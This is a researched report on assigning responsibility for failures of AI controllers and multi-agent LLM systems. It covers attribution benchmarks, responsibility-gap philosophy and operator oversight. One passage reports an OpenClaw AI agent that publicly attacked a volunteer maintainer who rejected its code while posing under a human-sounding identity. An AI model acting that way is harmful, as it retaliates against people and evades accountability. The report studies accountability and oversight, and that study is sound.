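Unlike the feeder, whose equation is known, a neural network that steers a machine has no equation that people can read. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, treated such a controller as a black box and ran it repeatedly in a simulator. In their test case, a neural network steered a simulated car along a track with obstacles. For each crash, they looked for a smallest set of obstacles that would still produce the same crash if all the others were removed.

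The researchers had to adapt the theory to a machine that acts over time. An obstacle that the car's sensor never detected cannot be part of the explanation. They also had to tell crashes apart, because removing an obstacle can prevent one collision and cause another. They counted two crashes as the same only if the car hit the same obstacle.

An exhaustive search runs the simulator on every combination of the obstacles the car observed, so each additional obstacle doubles the number of runs. The researchers' faster method first removes obstacles at random in 200 trial runs to estimate each one's degree of responsibility. It then adds obstacles back in order of that estimate until the crash recurs, and trims the resulting set. The researchers compared the methods on 32 crashes, eight at each level of difficulty.

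| Obstacles on the track | Median runs, exhaustive search | Median runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search saved effort only on the two more crowded tracks. In every case, it found an explanation as small as the one from the exhaustive search, and the median explanation contained two or three obstacles. A few hundred runs are practical in a light driving simulator, but 399 runs would take more than two weeks in a detailed plant simulator that needs an hour per run, unless the plant owner could run many at once.

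The earlier method could only remove an obstacle or leave it in place, while industrial inputs such as temperatures and loads vary continuously. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the size of a change into account. An input's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that input that avoids the failure. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented it, so the earlier method gave all five a degree of 1. The new measure gave them degrees from 0.36 to 0.90, with the three highest going to the three obstacles that explained the crash. On two driving simulators, with 100 crashes for each type of track, the new ranking led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one.

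The scores depend on how the analyst measures distance. In the three-firm feeder example, the smallest cut by one firm that avoids the overload is 20 MW. The formula gives 1/21, or about 0.05, in megawatts and about 0.98 in gigawatts. The order of the scores can still guide a search, but a court could not interpret a figure such as 0.90 on its own.

Both studies show which features of the surroundings led to a crash, but not whether a well-designed controller should have coped with them, which is often what the supplier and the operating company disagree about. The researchers have also tested the approach only on simulated cars, and only the surroundings varied from run to run.

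### Finding the faulty step among AI agents

When language-model agents work on a task together, they leave a written log of their messages and actions. Researchers have tried to get AI to read such logs and name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues made this a standard test in 2025 with the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks, mostly web research and similar office work. A hand-built team of agents produced 58 of the logs, which tend to be long, and teams that software assembled automatically produced the other 126.

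The benchmark's target is the earliest decisive error, meaning the first step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for test that picks the earliest error when several qualify, so it shares that test's weakness. If a run contains two independent errors and either would have ruined the result, correcting only one may not rescue it, and the log may have no decisive error.

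On the automatically generated logs, the benchmark's original prompting methods named the right step at most 18% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing at 19%, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method traces the final error backwards through the steps that passed it on, checks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and then tries to identify which correction would have prevented the failure.

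*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how each agent used the information it received. In one log, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the error. Knowing only which agents had used which outputs gave mixed results, but checking how they had used them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The same distinction would matter in the false purity reading example, where the optimiser and the scheduler did not distort the number they received, but it was already wrong.

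In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models which decision caused the failure. This produced the highest scores so far on the hand-built logs.

| Logs and task | Best original method | Best 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built team, agent | 48% | 82% (Claude Opus 5, Zheng and colleagues) |
| Hand-built team, step | 7% | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8, Zheng and colleagues) |
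| Generated teams, agent | 60% | 69% (CHIEF, a method that turns logs into causal graphs, as listed by Liao and colleagues) |
| Generated teams, step | 18% | 54% (BLADE, Guo and colleagues) |

The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report for hand-built logs are consistent with a test on 28 of the 58 logs, so a single log would change a score by 3.6 points. None of these studies used the newest models, so current scores may be higher. The best published method still identifies the wrong step in almost half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

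Accuracy is much higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a program to recognise faulty steps from a language model's internal signals. It named the right step in 91% of Who&When Pro logs after training on others from the same benchmark, but in only 33% of the hand-built Who&When logs and 45% of the generated ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of 811 runs from one part of Who&When Pro, a leftover record revealed the planted step. They removed the record before testing because a method that used it would seem more accurate than it was.

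### Whether there is one right answer

Low scores may also mean that the benchmark requires a single correct answer where none exists. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that had led to failure in the 289 logs of MP-Bench. Any two experts disagreed about a step in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. Some of the disagreement was about method. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another saw nothing wrong with writing a program first.

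In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated AI because they counted reasonable answers as errors. They asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts' ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built logs and 0.79 on the generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies produced even higher scores.

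The objection is sound, but it does not explain all the low scores. A ranking can get partial credit, so these figures are not comparable with the share of steps a model gets exactly right. The experts also had a looser task than the Who&When annotators, because they could mark as many steps as they liked. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more agreement when annotators had fuller records and a stricter rule. Agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

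That rule may have helped because it settles which agent is responsible when one makes a mistake and another, assigned to check for it, misses it. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker. An engineer might reasonably prefer to fix the agent that made the mistake. If different firms supplied the two agents, each would have a financial reason to favour the rule that blames the other. An AI tool can give investigators a useful short list of steps to examine, but it should not decide which firm pays.

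### The evidence an investigator needs

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the records matter, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They kept the instructions and inputs that each agent received as well as its output. An AI investigator that was given the correct answer to the original task named the right step in 30% of runs with the full record and 17% with outputs alone. The figure rose to 33% when the investigator could also rerun the system from a chosen point. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, which contain only outputs, nobody could reliably identify the cause.

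Physical systems need the same kinds of evidence, plus a record of the plant itself.

| Evidence | What it is for | Why another firm may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs, outputs and commands | Establishing what happened first and who relied on whose output | The firm that ran the system holds the logs and may keep them confidential or delete them |
| Model version, settings and instructions | Testing the system that made the decision, not a later one | A supplier or cloud host can update a model without telling its customers' trading partners |
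| Forecasts, alarms and warnings that each party received | Judging what it knew or should have known | They sit in internal systems and could count against the firm in court |
| A simulation that can replay the event | Checking what would have happened if one decision had been different | It needs a working copy of the controller and a model of the plant, and both may be trade secrets |

The black-box methods for neural controllers avoid part of the problem because they do not require access to the network's internals, but an investigator still needs permission to run the network hundreds of times. Language-model agents vary from run to run, so an investigator would have to repeat each replay many times and report the probability that the harm recurs.

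Firms may also refuse to share such evidence with each other. Even the Spanish government's blackout inquiry had little permission to publish the information companies gave it. Some liability laws use presumptions to ease the burden of proof for people who cannot get such evidence.

On the invented feeder, the grid company's meters would show how much each of the five firms drew during the hour. From those readings, the company could calculate the degree of 1/2 and the Shapley share of 1/5, if the other firms' bookings are held fixed. To find out whether a firm's software expected the hour to be crowded, or what the other four schedulers would have done if one had stayed out, it would also need records and working copies of the software from all five firms, some of which may compete with one another.

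## Many contributors and responsibility gaps

Suppose the five firms on the feeder handed over all their records. The grid company might find that one of them had ignored a warning, so somebody was responsible all along but had been hard to identify. Or it might find that all five had taken reasonable care and the feeder had overloaded anyway, which could mean that nobody was responsible.

Discussions of AI often merge the problem of many hands with responsibility gaps. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people or organisations contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 with government officials in mind, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. A responsibility gap exists when someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions of responsibility.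 Better logs and clearer job descriptions make it easier to find a responsible person among many contributors, but even complete records can't identify one if nobody meets those conditions.

A responsibility gap is also more than bad luck. When lightning destroys a well-protected transformer, few people feel that somebody ought to answer for it. They are more likely to feel that way if a company installed the machine that did the damage and profits from using it.

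### Matthias's argument and its critics

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create such gaps. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it operates deprives both its makers and its users of that foresight and control.
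3. For some of what such machines do, therefore, nobody is responsible.

With an ordinary product, Matthias explained, the instructions divide responsibility between user and manufacturer. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. A learning machine's behaviour is not fixed in this way. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adapting to passenger flow, and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software had changed its own settings since installation. The software also learns by trial and error, so its design makes some errors unavoidable.

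One objection to the first premise is that people can exercise control earlier and indirectly. Drunk drivers may have little control at the moment of a crash, but they could have decided not to drive. The lift's manufacturer could have added a fixed rule that no passenger waits longer than five minutes. The six-month review and the fixed limits at Yokkaichi were examples of this kind of control. Matthias accepted in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but called this a different point. The difference may not matter much to a victim. The objection is strongest when one firm sets the limits. It is weaker for the feeder, where each firm may have set sensible limits for its own scheduler but none could limit the total.

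Critics of the second premise reply that makers can often foresee the kind of failure, though not the particular instance. A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 actions a year. If one in 100,000 is harmful, its maker should expect about one harmful action a year without knowing when it will happen. Matthias anticipated this objection and answered that a statistic about lifts does not guarantee that a given lift will work. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as rates. A haulier that stops servicing the brakes on a thousand trucks is responsible for the crashes that result, even if it could not predict which trucks would crash.

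This reply does not hold for a new kind of failure, such as the July 2024 loss of demand in Virginia. That kind of failure was no longer new when it happened again in July 2026, so the people who could have changed the settings had a much weaker excuse.

A third group of critics accepts that nobody may have had enough control or foresight, but thinks people can take on responsibility through their roles. A ship's captain answers for the ship even if a sailor made the mistake. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes "shared responsibilization" along these lines for medicine. A plant manager could agree in advance to explain the AI's failures and put them right. That would ensure that somebody answers for them, but it would not make the manager blameworthy for something nobody could have prevented. The role also needs to carry real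 authority. Otherwise it only determines who takes the blame, which is a familiar risk for control-room operators.

*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) goes further and concludes that AI does not undermine our practice of holding people responsible. According to the paper, we can reasonably regard an AI system as a thing to manage, not as someone to resent. That is a good reason not to blame an AI controller, but showing that some person deserves the blame instead would take another argument.

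Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing about military robots in 2016, accepted some responsibility gaps. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if the risks are low and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps are acceptable, but point out that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is disputed.

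### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that "the responsibility gap" is at least four problems. The examples in this table are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A learned controller and an unusual feedstock together ruin a batch in a way no engineer could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | An operator cannot tell the next shift why the AI opened a valve |
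| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public grid company cannot say why its software cut off one town first, because a contractor keeps the code secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | A vendor's engineers leave plant safety to the customer, who assumes the vendor has taken care of it |

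Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. Software that explains the AI's moves would help the operator talk to the next shift, but it would not make anyone culpable for the ruined batch. Insurance would pay for the batch without closing any of the four gaps. A gap can also exist when nothing has gone wrong. The Yokkaichi trial was successful, but the operators who phoned a colleague about the AI's unfamiliar moves still had a small gap in moral accountability.

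Santoni de Sio and Mecacci disagree with Matthias about the cause. They argue that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, which adds opacity and unpredictability. The Virginia events support this view, because fixed protection settings caused those failures. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also describe the gaps' practical effects: people who can expect a legitimate excuse have less reason to prevent harm, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

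### Committees, companies and networks

A group can produce an outcome for which none of its members seems responsible. In papers from 2011 and 2012, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees examined when this happens. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they were capable of moral choice, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. They count an action as a contribution if it was a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to produce the outcome. If nobody meets all the conditions, there is a responsibility void.

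Like Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, this test counts all five firms on the feeder as contributors, because it takes only four bookings to overload it. If a quieter hour was available, each firm could also have avoided contributing, so there is no responsibility void.

Now suppose that charging must happen in one of two equally cheap hours, that the feeder has 30 MW of other load in both, and that every firm's software picks one of them at random. Whichever hour a firm picks, there is a 5 in 16 chance that at least three of the other four will pick it too and overload the feeder. Neither hour is safer, so if these are the only options, nobody had an opportunity to avoid contributing, and there is a void. But suppose one firm could have put 10 MW in each hour. If three other firms picked the same hour, the load would be exactly 100 MW, which the feeder can carry. If all four did,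 the feeder would be overloaded even without this firm, so its 10 MW would never be a necessary part of the overload. The void therefore exists only because somebody chose to build software that could not split a booking.

The discussion so far has assumed that a firm can be responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended that idea in *Group Agency* (2011), partly because a group can reach decisions that most of its members reject. In a hypothetical example, a safety committee will let an AI run a distillation column overnight only if the alarms are reliable and staff live close enough to respond.

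| Member | Are the alarms reliable? | Are staff close enough? | Should the AI run overnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it will approve the plan, although two of its three members think the AI should not run. After an accident, those two could say that they had judged it unsafe, and the first member could say that one vote did not decide the outcome. List and Pettit would hold the committee or the company responsible. They argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Holding the group responsible does not excuse the individuals, who may still be responsible for designing a poor voting rule or carrying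 out a bad decision.

A chain of independent firms doesn't meet these conditions, because it has no procedure for forming a judgement or choosing an option. By List and Pettit's argument, each firm can therefore bear responsibility, but the network as a whole can't. Braham and van Hees's method can still apply to the chain, since it needs only a set of options for each participant and a rule that connects their choices to the outcome. On the feeder, the rule is addition. In a real supply chain, the firms may not know the rule or even who the other participants are, and they are excused if their ignorance is reasonable.

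The lack of a common procedure may itself be somebody's fault. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to organise when the need for action is obvious. By that standard, data-centre owners and grid companies in Virginia had a duty to set up a common procedure once they knew how the disconnections happened. A firm that tried to do so and was refused would have a good defence.

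### Four barriers

Even when somebody is responsible, other obstacles can prevent them from being held accountable. Nissenbaum described four in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) updated them for machine learning.

The first barrier on the list is many hands, which occurs at several levels. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail too. Machine learning adds more contributors, because developers often start from a model that another company has trained, and many people worked on that model too.

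The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as an unavoidable part of software. Once a tool can reliably catch a certain error, leaving it in place looks negligent rather than unavoidable. But machine learning makes it more plausible to call errors unavoidable, because even a well-built model will sometimes be wrong. Cooper and colleagues describe a tumour detector that is right 94% of the time. If its accuracy drops, the developers can blame a bug, and if it misses one patient's tumour, they can say the error was within the expected 6%. The vendor of a model that predicts pump failures could use the same two excuses.

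People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that manufacturers sometimes blame the user instead, as happened after crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Amazon attributed the outage involving its coding agent Kiro to user error, and outsiders lack the records to judge whether that was fair.

The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which a company keeps the rights to its software and the profits from it but disclaims liability for harm in its terms of service. For example, AWS's contracts limited customers to credits after the 2025 outage.

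None of these barriers is inevitable. Cooper and colleagues point out that many researchers treated discrimination by algorithms as a fault to correct, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or a statistical fact, and expectations of developers rose. They recommend standards of care and audits at each stage of development, and liability without proof of fault for some harms. An audit of the sensor model could have caught the false purity reading.

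### How far each firm can see

Audits are harder when the stages belong to different companies. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) used the term "accountability horizon" for the point in an algorithmic supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see. A manufacturer may know its integrator but not which company trained the underlying model, and the model's developer may not know that the manufacturer exists.

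According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), there is no standard way to audit or trace a failure across such a chain. A supplier can update a base model and introduce an error into a customer's product without the customer knowing or being able to reverse the change. The customer then blames the update, and the supplier blames how the customer integrated the model. The paper calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Under the earlier distinction, though, this is a problem of many hands, because one of the two explanations may well be right and comparing the old and new versions could help show which.

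Working out who is responsible could start with a map of the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 organisations, using a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The search began with 36 large model providers, so coverage is best around those companies and probably thin for a regional integrator of factory equipment. Public documents also leave out private deals. An investigator could use the map to find which companies to ask about a failure, but not to find which version of a model was running when it happened.

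### Whether accountability can be impossible

Cooper and colleagues treat the barriers as things that people can weaken. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that this is too optimistic. In some arrangements of people, technology and institutions, they say, nobody can fill the role of the one who answers, and effort will not help until the arrangement changes. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability" because the arrangement itself makes accountability impossible from the start.

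The researchers searched an academic database, which returned 472 results, and selected 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project, 13 of them with technical specialists. They used both sources to identify 20 conditions that undermine accountability, and turned each into a question, such as whether anyone can trace a harm to a specific decision.

The researchers tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library, after the volunteer rejected its code. The agent used a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

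That score is less striking than it looks, because current AI systems would generally fail three of the questions even if the owner had accepted full responsibility in writing. Those questions concern whether the actor is a legal person, whether the AI has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have picked an extreme case.

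An AI-run order chain is a better test for industry. In an invented example, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each use an AI agent to place orders or plan production. Customers buy a steady 100 cases a week, but small differences between the agents' decisions grow along the chain. The distributor orders 900 cases in one week, then none for eight weeks. The factory hires a night shift and soon has to lay it off. The table applies six of the questions, reworded for this case.

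| Question | Answer for the order chain | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Does each firm have someone accountable for its agent? | Yes, if it has named a manager | A decision by the firm |
| Is it clear which firm answers for the swing as a whole? | No, because each contract covers only two neighbours | A contract that covers the whole chain |
| Can anyone trace the swing to particular decisions? | Only with logs from all the firms | An agreement to keep and share logs |
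| Can people keep up with the agents? | Yes, because weekly orders leave time to check large ones | Faster ordering would make it harder |
| Can the accountable managers intervene? | Yes in their own firms, but not elsewhere in the chain | A coordinator with the power to cap orders |
| Can the AI understand or learn from being held to account? | No | Nothing at present |

The distributor can answer for the order of 900 cases, and its managers could have capped the agent's spending. But nobody answers for the way the swing in orders grows along the chain. Nguyen and colleagues are right that more effort inside each firm would not fix this. Even if every manager perfectly explained their own agent's orders, the factory would still have nobody to question about their combined effect.

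But the remedies in the table are ordinary business arrangements, and the claim risks becoming true by definition. If the firms agree to share logs and somebody then traces the swing, a critic could say effort made accountability possible after all. The researchers could reply that the agreement changed the arrangement. To test the claim, they would have to specify in advance which changes count as effort and which create a new arrangement.

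The paper's discussion is more moderate than its summary. It places the conditions on a scale of how hard they are to fix. Firms can fix some with existing measures, while most would need new rules or incentives, which are possible but contested. Only the hardest are impossible to fix, because they would require an AI system to have capacities it lacks, such as the ability to experience punishment. This impossibility matters only if someone proposes holding the AI itself responsible for the harm.

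### Holding the AI itself to account

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign as needed. An AI agent could then be subject to sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. The proposal draws on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because the owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

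The case they consider most urgent is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They also mention a supply-chain failure caused by an agent that runs on open-source code from developers around the world, where liability is hard to trace to any one developer.

Nguyen and colleagues' objection that an AI cannot experience punishment does not defeat this idea, because a creditor can be paid from the sale of a ship even though the ship feels nothing. A more practical difficulty is that an ordering agent's software, unlike a ship, may have no resale value, and its owner could start another copy the same day. Victims would be compensated only if the agent had to hold money or insurance. In a 2021 paper, List suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or some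 arrangement transfers liability.

The proposal solves a problem that most industrial AI doesn't yet have. A court can find the owners of the controllers at Yokkaichi and the purchasing agents at Walmart. Making the agent a separate defendant could even help such owners, who might put little money in the agent's account and leave victims to claim only against that.

### Who experts think should act

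Another approach is to ask who should prevent harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put this question to 272 AI experts in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They rated only risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

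| Actor | Typical median rating for responsibility |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 |
| Members of the public and others affected by AI | 2–3 |

AI users also received at most a moderate rating. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of the experts chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. The experts agreed most about who had primary responsibility and less about who had a moderate share. Saeri and colleagues think some of this disagreement is about values, which more data would not settle. One example is whether a company that provides computing power should answer for what several AI agents do together.

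These ratings measure active responsibility for preventing harm, not blame after an accident. Each rating also combines who ought to act, who is able to and whose failure would let the harm happen. In a factory, those can be three different parties. The developer of a general-purpose model may be best able to make it more reliable, but only the operating company knows what a wrong valve position would do to its column.

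The list of actors has no separate category for integrators, and "user" could mean anyone from a purchasing clerk to a control-room operator. The experts assigned users only a small share of the responsibility for preventing harm, but at an industrial site a user may be the last person able to stop the machine.

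## The control-room operator as the accountable person

The most common official answer to the problem of many hands is to keep a person in charge. A trained operator approves what the AI proposes, or can override what it does, and so remains responsible for the plant's safety. CISA, ASD's ACSC and other agencies wrote in their December 2025 guidance that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to send its recommendations through the normal procedure for approving changes.

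There is a good case for making the operator accountable. Operators may know things that are missing from the AI's data, such as the presence of a crew working on a nearby pump, and they can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated. The agencies add that making decisions keeps operators in practice for emergencies. Naming one person also gives investigators a place to start, even when many suppliers were involved.

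However, the agencies wrote "humans", not "operators", and added that humans also make the tools for oversight and safety. Those humans include engineers, managers and suppliers. The agencies also warn that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice. A company that makes its operators answer for everything the AI does goes further than the guidance.

According to the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Control-room operators therefore need time to react, information that does not come from the AI, authority to act, practised skill and a way to run the plant without the AI.

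### Time to react

In a hypothetical example, a disturbance makes the level in a tank rise by half a percentage point per second. The tank is ten points from overflowing, so the operator has 20 seconds to act. The AI proposes opening a drain valve and asks the operator to approve. The operator would need two minutes to work out what is wrong and whether opening the valve is the right response, so to act before the tank overflows, they have to accept or reject the proposal without understanding it. If they accept, the log will record that a person approved the action, even though that person had no time to judge whether it was right.

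Engineers could give the operator more time by fitting a narrower inlet pipe. If the pipe slowed the rise to 0.05 points per second, the tank would take 200 seconds to overflow, leaving 80 seconds after the diagnosis. The pipe would also slow normal filling, so somebody has to decide whether the extra time is worth the lost output. That decision has more effect on whether oversight works than anything the operator does during the disturbance.

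Real disturbances can be this fast. In Virginia in July 2024, the data centres disconnected at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation in such cases because people are physically too slow to act.

An operator can also lack the time to check an AI's decisions when none of them is urgent. Google's cooling system chose an action every five minutes, or 12 an hour. An operator who took two minutes to check each one would spend 24 minutes of every hour on that system. Three such systems would need 72 minutes of checking an hour, more than one operator could do.

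Some decisions leave operators enough time to consider an AI's advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI advice tools in a grid control room. It offers several plans for relieving overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead, so operators can compare the plans and consult colleagues.

The effect of time pressure on people's reliance on AI is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one experiment in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. A hurried operator might therefore reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

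### Information that does not come from the AI

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. An operator who checks an AI's recommendation against the AI's own estimate of the plant's state could make a similar mistake. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against separate sensors, such as vibration or temperature gauges, and against their own senses.

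AI that filters alarms can make independent checks harder, because it may hide the alarm that would have exposed its mistake. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a hypothetical nuclear control room whose owner has sharply reduced staffing because this kind of AI sorts the alarms.

People may also ignore independent information when they have it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them. It causes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it.

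*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
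|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In a larger study, 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged which patients would soon need emergency care. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. The AI's explanations made little difference, even when they did not support its prediction. This casts doubt on the agencies' advice that operators ask for explanations of AI output.

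Other studies found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), participants made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. Members of the general public followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9%), and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak automation bias or none in seven studies that gave experts tasks from their own field.

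The radiologists were experts too, so expertise alone does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Plants could copy this by having operators record their own diagnosis first, when there is time.

Operators may also be less likely to reject a recommendation when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, the software encourages operators to accept it.

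### Advice during an alarm flood

Most of this research comes from medicine or laboratory tasks. Two papers, apparently about the same experiment, come closer to industry because their participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people working with and without AI advice, 47 in total. The AI group reacted and recovered faster, followed the correct procedure more closely and reported less workload. But outcomes such as plant shutdowns were about the same in both groups, and the AI group had less situational awareness (understanding of what was happening in the plant), although the paper's abstract reports that awareness increased. The AI group also scored lower on overall performance, but this is hard to interpret because the paper at one point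 bases the score on recovery time, which was shorter in the AI group.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, watched 92 people, mostly engineering students, use four versions of the control room. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them ignored the other alarms. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions right away. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. When the AI seemed to conflict with the procedures, participants stopped using it.

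The students had only an hour of training, and experienced operators would probably do better. But the experiment suggests that in an alarm flood, AI advice can give operators one more thing to check. A simpler change, colouring the alarms by priority, helped a lot. The group without it took longer to respond and had to find the critical alarm by trial and error.

### Authority and practised skill

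*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the AI, train on cases where it is wrong, and not be penalized in their careers for overriding it when their employer measures throughput. The operators at Yokkaichi asked a colleague whether they could switch off the AI, although they already had the power to do so. If a plant rewards low steam use, an operator who switches off a steam-saving controller may look inefficient, and nobody will see any accident this prevented.

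Authority is of little use to an operator who has forgotten how to run the process. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that prepares them. According to *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), Bainbridge also argued that automation turns people into passive monitors, a role they perform poorly.

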